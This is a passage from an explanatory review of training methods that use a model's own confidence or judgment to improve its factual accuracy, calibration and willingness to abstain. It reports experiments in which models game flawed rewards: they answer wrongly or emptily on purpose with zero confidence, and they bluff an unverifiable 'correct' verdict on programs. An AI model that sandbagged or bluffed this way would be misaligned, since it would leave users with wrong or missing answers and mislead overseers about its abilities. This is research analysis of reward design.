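Repeated sampling measures what a model tends to produce, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* that a model may recognize a claim as false even when it tends to produce it. They therefore asked the model directly whether each claim was true. GPT-3.5 again splits a text into claims and writes a question for each. The model being trained is given the question, with the claim as a proposed answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score. A text's score is the average of its claims' scores, and the highest-scoring texts become the preferred ones in training.

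With no outside help, self-judgment did about as well as repeated sampling, but neither improved accuracy much. On a benchmark of biographies, 30.7% of Llama-1's claims were correct before training. Training raised this to 30.9% with the sampling method, as rerun by Zhang and colleagues, and to 31.3% with self-judgment. For Llama-2, either method raised it from 40.5% to 42.7%. These gains are far smaller than those Tian and colleagues reported. The untrained models also got far fewer claims right on this benchmark, so it probably asks about less famous people, which leaves both methods less knowledge to draw on.

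Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they first taught the model to judge answers. They sampled 30 of its answers to each of tens of thousands of questions, and a separate program compared these with gold answers. They then trained the model to mark the right ones true and the wrong ones false. With this judge, the biographies reached 38.3% for Llama-1 and 46.5% for Llama-2. Most of the gain therefore came from gold answers, even though none of them concerned the biographies. This suggests that a model can learn to judge on checkable questions and apply the skill to texts that nobody has checked, at least when both involve recalling facts.

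The same experiments give some direct evidence about misconceptions through TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular false belief. Before the extra teaching, Llama-2 rated the right answer as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, it did so 79.8% of the time. The teaching raised these figures to 59.0% and 84.7%, so misconceptions remained much harder to recognize.

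Training on such a weak signal had mixed effects. Llama-2's share of truthful free-form answers on TruthfulQA fell from 50.4% to 44.5% when it learned from its untaught judgments, but rose to 55.1% when it learned from the taught judge. Llama-1's share rose with either judge, and on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, even the untaught judge raised Llama-2's accuracy from 28.9% to 43.2%. The near-chance discrimination is a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of training.

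### Why repeated training sharpens beliefs

Each of these experiments scored one batch of texts and trained the model on it once. Reinforcement learning repeats this cycle, and the updated model produces both the next answers and their scores. Most of the research on this repeated training uses mathematics, where researchers can check against known correct answers whether the model is improving.

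Two kinds of reward are common. A majority-vote reward samples several answers to a question and gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. The most common answer serves as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the gold label. A confidence reward scores each answer by the probabilities the model assigns to the words in it, with more probable answers scoring higher.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that, under simplifying assumptions, three common confidence rewards all make a model's output less varied. A small calculation shows why. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that they use in the proofs, each update multiplies the probability of an answer $a$ by a factor that grows with its reward $r(a)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

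$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{\eta\, r(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the reward is the logarithm of the answer's own probability, this becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p(a)^{1+\eta}.$$

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\eta = 1$, each update squares these numbers and rescales them. Over three updates, the leading answer rises from 50% to 66%, 87% and then 98%. A majority-vote reward has a similar effect, raising it to 73%, 88% and then 95%. Neither calculation uses any information about which answer is right.

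Such training can still raise accuracy. For example, suppose a model is given 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most likely answer is right and has a probability of 50%. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong, and the right one has a probability of 30%. Before training, the model is right 42% of the time on average. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most likely answer and is right 60% of the time. It has learned no new mathematics, and it now never gives the right answer to the other 40 questions, which it used to get right 30% of the time.

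Real results show the same trade-off. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with a majority-vote reward. Its average accuracy over six mathematics tests rose from 25.7% to 33.0%, but the chance that at least one of eight answers was right fell from 54.8% to 47.1%. Training with gold labels instead raised accuracy to 38.9% and left the chance of a right answer among eight about the same, at 55.5%.

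The same calculation applies to Ana's promise. If a model excuses her in 70% of its answers, two of these updates with the confidence reward would raise that to 97%. The model would sound much surer of its verdict without having considered anything new.

### Rise and collapse in mathematics

In practice, accuracy often rises and then falls, rather than levelling off as it does in the simple calculation. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding it for assigning probabilities far from an even spread over all possible tokens. Its accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 52.4% to 58.3% by step 20 of training, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. With the other two confidence rewards, this model's training broke down completely within 40 steps.

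The early gain came from better formatting. At the start, 67 of the model's answers were in the wrong format, and 31 of those were otherwise correct. After 20 steps, only three were in the wrong format. The number of correct answers in any format barely changed over those 20 steps, from 291 to 289, and then fell to 261 by step 40.

Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to a loss of self-correction. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often show that a model is reconsidering its reasoning, became rarer as training went on. In one example, after 40 training steps, a model correctly worked out the remainder of a polynomial division. After 80 steps, it added five terms incorrectly and gave the wrong answer without checking it.

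Not every model declined. A smaller Qwen model with extensive mathematical training improved from 53.2% to 67.0% over the same 80 steps, probably because its leading answers were more often right. The assistant version of Qwen2.5-3B, whose answers varied less to begin with, got worse from the start, falling from 63.6% to 49.6%. With one of the rewards, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on the 500-problem test but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on a harder competition, so a developer who checked only the easier test would have missed the decline.

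Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found the same rise and fall with majority voting on mathematics and logic puzzles. In one run, they used gold labels to remove questions with wrong majority answers from the training signal, and the model remained stable. Wrong pseudo-labels were therefore the main cause of the collapse, and training on the model's own answers was not enough to produce it.

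They also tracked how often the majority answer was right, and found that this share kept falling before performance dropped sharply. The simple calculation doesn't account for this decline because it treats each question separately. In a real model, training on one question changes the answers to others, so rewarding a wrong method on hard problems can make the model get easier ones wrong. Those errors produce more wrong pseudo-labels, and the next round of training starts with a worse model.

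Tan and colleagues measured errors in the reward itself, first as the average gap between the reward an answer gets and the reward it should get. Suppose 16 samples contain ten copies of one wrong answer, four copies of the right answer and two other wrong answers. Majority voting gives the ten wrong copies 1 instead of 0 and the four right ones 0 instead of 1, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If the ten copies had been right, every reward would have been correct. The errors therefore concentrate on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

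The other two measures track how closely the reward follows the model's own beliefs, and whether errors come more from rewarding wrong answers or from failing to reward right ones. To compare the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems and corrupted the correct rewards. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. In ordinary training, the errors from majority voting shifted toward rewarding wrong answers.

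A softer reward, equal to the share of samples that give the same answer, seems safer in the example above, where it lowers the average gap from 0.88 to 0.59. But in the main experiment it left the model at 27.1% on average, well below the 33.0% it reached with majority voting. A reward from a language model acting as judge did worse still, reducing the average to 13.4%.

### False claims inside rewarded answers

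Evidence that repeated training reinforces false beliefs about facts is newer and less direct. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied reinforcement learning on trivia and on questions about stories and articles to find out what happens to false statements that a model makes along the way. The training used labels, since they rewarded final answers that matched a gold answer.

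Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take this back a line later, and still give a correct final answer. The reward applies to the whole text, so training also makes the false sentence more likely. Across the six models tested, the share of reasoning sentences that contained a false claim ranged from about 27% to 55%.

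Atmakuru and Goyal turned false claims from rewarded texts into multiple-choice questions. Each question had four false options, including the model's own earlier claim. On average, the model chose that claim 4.83 percentage points more often after the training step that rewarded it than before. The increase was only 0.17 points for false claims that the model made on questions outside the training set, which received no reward. This comparison rules out a general change in the model as the main cause.

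The models memorized claims they retracted about as strongly as the ones they let stand. Memorization was stronger on hard questions, where few answers earned a reward and each rewarded answer therefore influenced the model more. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, reduced memorization by only about half a point in the tests on stories and articles. Another full pass through the training questions did not erase it either.

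An increase of five points is modest, and a model that picks a false claim from a list of false claims won't necessarily make that claim unprompted. But these models had a correct reward for every final answer. In label-free self-training, the final answer can be wrong too, and a model that keeps making the same false claim would earn more reward for it. The problem would probably be at least as bad there, although this experiment did not test that.

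### Remedies and what they require

Several groups have tried to keep the benefits of majority voting without the collapse. The table gives average scores, in percent, for three of the remedies. All three groups trained their models on mathematics. The models and tests differ from row to row, so the scores don't show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Before training | Majority vote | With the remedy | Gold labels throughout |
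|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels for 20% of questions (Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B) | 25.4 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Pooled answers from two models (Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 25.7 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Less weight on split votes (Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B) | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |

The first remedy uses gold labels for a limited number of selected questions. A small program uses the model's internal states and the distribution of its answers to predict where the majority answer is wrong and would mislead training most. Wang and colleagues obtained gold labels for those questions, kept the majority answer where the program rated it reliable, and dropped the rest. Selecting the questions this way was essential. When they got gold labels for a random 20% of questions and used majority votes for the others, the average was 35.5%, slightly worse than with no gold labels,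 because the few correct labels couldn't make up for the wrong ones that remained.

Tan and colleagues instead trained two models side by side on different shares of the questions, and used the pooled answers of both to set the reward. One model's confident mistake then counts for less if the other disagrees. After training, they merged the two models into one. Their method beat the best rival label-free method they tested, which reached 35.3%. But pooling can only correct mistakes that the models don't share, and two models that learned from the same text are likely to have the same misconceptions.

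Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) propose the third remedy in *RESTRAIN*. They found that when few samples agree, the majority answer is often wrong, even though a right answer is often among the samples. Their method weights every answer by how common it is, gives less weight to questions on which the starting model was inconsistent, and penalizes all answers to a question when almost none agree.

The near tie with gold labels in the table is slightly misleading, because two of the six tests cover science and they raise the method's average. The method beat training with gold labels on both, by 80.9% to 73.7% on the larger one. On the four mathematics tests it averaged about 46%, compared with 49% for gold labels and 40% for majority voting. The science result is encouraging evidence of transfer, since none of the training questions in that run were about science. But science questions mix recall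 with reasoning, so the result isn't evidence that the method makes a model more accurate about plain facts.

*SpeCal* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, compares the model's internal representations of all its answers to a question, because two sets of answers can have identical vote counts but come from very different internal processes. It gives more weight to questions where these representations vary in an organized way, and to answers whose representation fits the pattern formed by the others. On two 8-billion-parameter models, it outperformed the strongest competing label-free methods by 2.7 points in mathematics and 1.1 points in general reasoning. Since an answer still gains weight by resembling the others, the method could probably favor a widely shared mistake too.

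These methods address the main cause of collapse in mathematics, but only some of them could run on a question like the one about Ana's promise. Pooling models, discounting split votes and comparing internal states need no gold labels during training, but researchers could tell that they helped only because the tests had known answers. Stopping before the decline is the simplest precaution, but even that requires a test that shows when the decline begins. If a model's moral verdicts became steadily more uniform, its developers would have no comparable way to tell whether further training was making them better or worse. They could pay for labels on a fifth of the questions, but they would first have to decide whose verdicts to use.

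## Calibration: rewarding stated confidence that matches accuracy

Majority voting and related methods use a model's confidence to make its answers more accurate. Training can also aim to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy. A model that can't establish where the botanist was born might say "Linz, but I'm only 40% sure". That figure would be useful to a reader if about 40% of such answers were right.

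### Measuring calibration

Formally, a model is calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q$$

for every confidence $q$ that it gives. Nobody can check this exactly, because a model might state 83% only twice. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

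$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model's answers to 100 questions fall into three bins:

| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.125. It measures the size of the mismatch but not its direction. The model's average confidence is 74.5% and its accuracy is 66%, so it is overconfident overall, though underconfident in the lowest bin.

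Like Cacioli's Model A, a model that gets 66 of the 100 questions right and states 66% every time has an ECE of zero but uninformative confidence. Another model also gets 66 right, but it states 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 30% on the other 40, of which it gets 12 right. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence is far more useful.

The Brier score distinguishes these two models. For each answer, it is $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model that always states 66% averages 0.22, and the more informative one averages 0.14.

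The Brier score also makes honest reporting the best policy. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being right that the botanist was born in Linz. If it states 0.6, the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it states 1.0, it pays nothing when right and 1 when wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.40. In general, a model with chance $p$ of being right that states $q$ can expect a penalty of

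$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The model's stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero when $q = p$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some natural-looking penalties lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome rather than its square, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0, so it would do better by exaggerating.

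### How overconfident models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to state their confidence in their answers to several kinds of question. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for newer ones.

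The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy ones, such as school science. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and state the chance that the guess was within a set number of years of the real age. They compared these answers with the true chance from official life tables. With a margin of one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, and one likely cause is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

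Models that reason at length before answering did better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance, compared with 0.48 for the others.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

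$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

A right answer earns 1 if the model states full confidence and 0 if it states none. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence and 0 with none.

Damani and colleagues proved that a model can't do well under this reward by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence each time. A model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right can expect a reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance.

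Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with the answer, and then stated its confidence as a number. The researchers tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six benchmarks not used in training, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. For discrimination in the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

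| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | Discrimination | Six other tests: accuracy (%) | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

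The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with the ECE falling from 0.26 under the correctness reward to 0.10 and accuracy nearly unchanged. The written discussion of possible errors helped, but the reward mattered more. Without the discussion, the Brier-trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was only 0.09, whereas asking the correctness-trained model for such a discussion lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

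On unfamiliar tasks, the correctness reward made calibration worse than in the base model, and the Brier term roughly halved the calibration error. SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, includes a question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both trained models named the wrong person, but their stated confidence was 100% with the correctness reward and 25% with the Brier term.

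An average ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the error varied widely between tasks. On TriviaQA, it was only 0.06. On SimpleQA, where the model got 12% of the questions right, it was 0.34, and most of that must be overconfidence because the model had so few right answers to be underconfident about. On CommonsenseQA, where the model got 91% right, the error was 0.30, and by the same reasoning most of it must be underconfidence. The model had apparently learned to state middling confidence on unfamiliar material, the same failing Michael and colleagues found in untreated models.

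CommonsenseQA also shows that a model can be well calibrated even when its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09 because it stated between 85% and 100% confidence for every answer and happened to be right 91% of the time. Its discrimination was 0.50. The model trained with the Brier term had a worse ECE but a discrimination of 0.73.

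### Rewards that encourage deliberate failure

The reward needs to balance correctness and confidence carefully. If the reward is the Brier term alone, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average for an honest attempt, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with no confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

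In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) worked out which rewards have this flaw, among all those that depend on the stated confidence and on whether the answer is right. They also compared thirteen rewards in training. Doubling the weight of the Brier term is enough to produce the flaw. An honest attempt then earns $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose at any question it would probably get wrong.

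Qwen2.5-3B, a small assistant model, did roughly this on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. Its accuracy on easy questions fell from 63% with the correctness reward to 53% with the doubled Brier term, and its accuracy on hard ones fell from 21% to 10%. With the ordinary Brier weight, it scored 63% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. Some models trained with flawed rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

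A flawed reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled term left accuracy almost unchanged, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even for the easy problems. Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differed, so a developer who saw no harm on one dataset could still see it on another.

Rewards without the flaw still produce different results. Some penalize overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others do the opposite. In theory, a model does best under all of them by stating its true chance of being correct. Training never reaches that ideal, and the models' remaining errors were mostly in the direction their reward penalized less. The correctness reward, which doesn't penalize confidence at all, generally left models the most overconfident.

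All of these rewards need known answers, because something outside the model must establish which answers are right before $a$ can be set to 1 or 0. Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as a model's accurate description of its own behavior, but they note that the model can't compute for itself whether an answer is correct.

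### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

Two recent methods try to improve calibration without labels. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that base models are often better calibrated, though less accurate, than the assistants developers make from them. Their method therefore uses the base model's confidence in place of the label.

In one example, two models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The stronger model gives 10% for half of the cases (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B), an average of 40%. The weaker model gives 50% every time. They can't both be calibrated, because the overall rate can't be both 40% and 50%. If the weaker model is calibrated, the stronger one must be wrong somewhere. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, raising the stronger model's estimates from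 10% to 20% and from 70% to 80%. This keeps the 60-point gap between the groups and brings the average to 50%.

This correction lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in A and B are, as long as they average 50%. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that the method always reduces the error if the reference model is calibrated and the two models contradict each other. If the models don't contradict each other, no correction is guaranteed to reduce the error, even though the stronger model may still be miscalibrated.

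The correction depends on the reference being calibrated. If investments actually doubled 40% of the time, the stronger model's average was already right, and the same correction would worsen its Brier score by 0.01. Kong and colleagues show that a slightly miscalibrated reference can still help if the gain outweighs its error, but we can't tell whether it does from the two models' outputs alone.

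They tested the method on three assistant models of about 8 billion parameters, using two multiple-choice benchmarks and reading confidence from token probabilities. The ECE fell by between 31% and 85% in all six comparisons, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On CommonsenseQA, the method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.200 to 0.029, while a standard correction fitted to known answers reached 0.094. On a benchmark of general knowledge, the method lowered the same model's ECE only from 0.242 to 0.168, while the standard correction reached 0.035. These are good results for a method that uses no labels, but the researchers knew the base models were suitable references because they had measured those models' calibration on questions with known answers.

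### Training on the model's own judgment

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses only one model. Its method, SECL, relies on the gap between producing an answer and judging one. As in the self-judgment method of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, the judgment is the probability that the model gives to "True". This probability is often better calibrated than the confidence the model states, so SECL uses it as the training target in place of a label.

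The model first answers a question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a range of ten percentage points. A frozen copy of the original model then judges the answer. Models tend to accept whatever answer they see, so the copy also judges several alternatives, and the target depends on how much more likely to be true it rates the chosen answer than the others. If the target and the stated confidence are more than one range apart, a small update moves the stated confidence toward the target:

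$$\text{new confidence} = c + 0.5 \times \text{clip}(c^* - c),$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $c^*$ is the target, and "clip" limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction. If the model states 90% and the judgment comes out at 30%, the update aims for 82.5%. These small steps prevent a single bad judgment from doing much harm. To save computing time, the model trains only in bursts of 50 questions, when a change in its outputs suggests that a new kind of question has arrived.

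Hedna and colleagues gave four small models 2,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. SECL reduced the ECE by 56% to 78%, for example from 0.256 to 0.056 for Google's Gemma 2-2B. When the subjects came in reverse order, the reductions were smaller, between 16% and 60%.

The other measures are much less encouraging. Discrimination fell for three of the four models, and Microsoft's Phi 3.5-Mini dropped from 0.60 to 0.52, close to chance. A model that states 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how accurate it is. After SECL, the four models scored between 0.222 and 0.254, with two slightly worse than 0.25. They had improved on their earlier scores, but probably much of the improvement came from no longer stating very high confidence, rather than from learning which answers to doubt. The judgments used as the training target discriminated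 better, at 0.65 to 0.72, so much of their information was lost in training.

SECL assumes that the model's judgments are better calibrated than its stated confidence. Hedna and colleagues chose the four models because they met this condition, and checking it required known answers. Qwen2.5-3B did not meet it, and SECL didn't help that model. They also tried replacing the judgments with agreement among ten samples, the signal used in majority voting. This raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.170 before any training to 0.432, because the samples agreed with each other far more often than they were correct. The training step teaches the model to match whatever signal it is given, even if that signal is overconfident.

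### What calibration leaves open

Even perfect calibration concerns only how often a model is right over many cases. Asked about the botanist, one of the two calibrated models described earlier, which each got 66 of 100 questions right, might say "Linz, 66%" and the other "Linz, 30%". Both answers are consistent with perfect calibration, but neither establishes where he was born. If the register were found and listed Linz, the second model could still be perfectly calibrated, since three in ten of its 30% answers are right.

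Whether a model counts as calibrated also depends on which questions are included. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of its answers about the birthplaces of 50 famous people and 50 obscure ones, and gets all of the famous people right but only 30 of the obscure ones. It is calibrated over the whole set, since 80 of its 100 answers are right, but on the obscure people alone it is right only 60% of the time.

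## Rewards that can check only part of an answer

Even a well-calibrated model has to decide when to answer and when to say "I don't know". Most tests favor answering. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such scoring is a large part of why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

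### The price of a wrong answer

Their remedy is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right can then expect to earn

$$p - k(1-p)$$

by answering. If answering should pay only above some confidence $t$, this amount has to be zero at $p = t$, which gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

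For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper gives 2 for this case, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 60% sure the botanist was born in Linz can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for saying so, so it should decline. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Without the penalty, it would expect 0.6 and 0.8 points and would answer both times.

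Unlike the Brier score, this rule doesn't require the model to output its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the threshold in each question, as some exams with negative marking do, because without it the model has no basis for setting how cautious to be.

The rule doesn't help a model whose confidence is no higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Cacioli's Model A, always 90% confident, would answer everything at a threshold of 75% and nothing at 95%.

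### What abstention rewards achieved

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule as a training reward. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that they varied. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right, got wrong or declined. Break-even confidence, which follows from the rewards, is the level above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

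| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Qwen: right | Wrong | Declined | Granite: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

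With the largest reward for declining, Qwen's right and wrong answers both fell by 17 points, so it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Declining at random would have lost more than two. The model therefore had some ability to pick out the questions it was likely to get wrong, but it still lost many right answers.

At most reward settings, Granite either answered nearly every question or declined nearly every one. It was right a little less than half the time, so with a reward of 0 for declining, it would earn more by declining everything than by answering everything. At that reward it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got most of those right, but with a slightly larger reward it stopped answering. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

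On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no such answers to reward. The trained model never declined, and it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching the model to decline before reinforcement learning, using examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a slightly lower reward for declining, this version declined 39% of the problems. It got 35% right, 31 points fewer than the model that never declined, and 26% wrong, only 8 points fewer.

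### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer earns 0, which matches Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a confidence threshold of 50%. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

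The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It indicates how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a newer version without the questions that had become too easy. In early December 2026, its lowest listed rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original questions.

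Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

The models' ranking depends on the penalty for errors. If each error subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable's score would drop to about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it as long as Carbon got about half the questions right. Someone might reasonably prefer Fable if they can easily check the answers, and Carbon if they can't.

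Artificial Analysis has also adopted part of the reform that Kalai and colleagues called for. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. Suppose a model knows half the answers, guesses at the rest and gets a fifth of those guesses right. Guessing instead of declining to answer adds 1 point to its index score for accuracy and subtracts 5 for hallucination.

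### A verdict that nobody can check

All these penalties require a known answer to every question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a reward can confirm one verdict but not the other. For example, if a model calls a program "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, running the program on that input confirms the verdict. Ordinary tests can't confirm the verdict "correct", because the program might still fail on an untested input.

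In the experiment, a model that answered "correct" earned a reward $b$ whether or not the program worked. A model that answered "buggy" earned $r$ if a checker accepted its counterexample, and nothing otherwise. One program was meant to compute terms of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplied by $n-2$ instead of $n-1$. For the fifth term of the sequence 1, 3, 5, …, it returned 7 instead of 9. A model would earn $r$ for submitting this input as a counterexample, or $b$ for wrongly calling the program correct.

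Let $p$ be the model's success rate, the share of its counterexamples on buggy programs that the checker accepts. An honest attempt then earns $pr$ on average, and a bluff earns $b$ for certain. This gives a rule of thumb that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

If $p = 0.7$, $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, an attempt earns 0.7 on average, the ratio is 1.4, and training should preserve honesty. If $r$ is 0.6 instead, an attempt earns 0.42 on average, the ratio is 0.84, and bluffing earns more. The training algorithm samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts with $r = 0.6$, the expected average is 0.46, so bluffs earn 0.04 more than the average and attempts are expected to earn 0.04 less. The difference is small, but on average it favors bluffing in every group that contains both kinds of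 answer.

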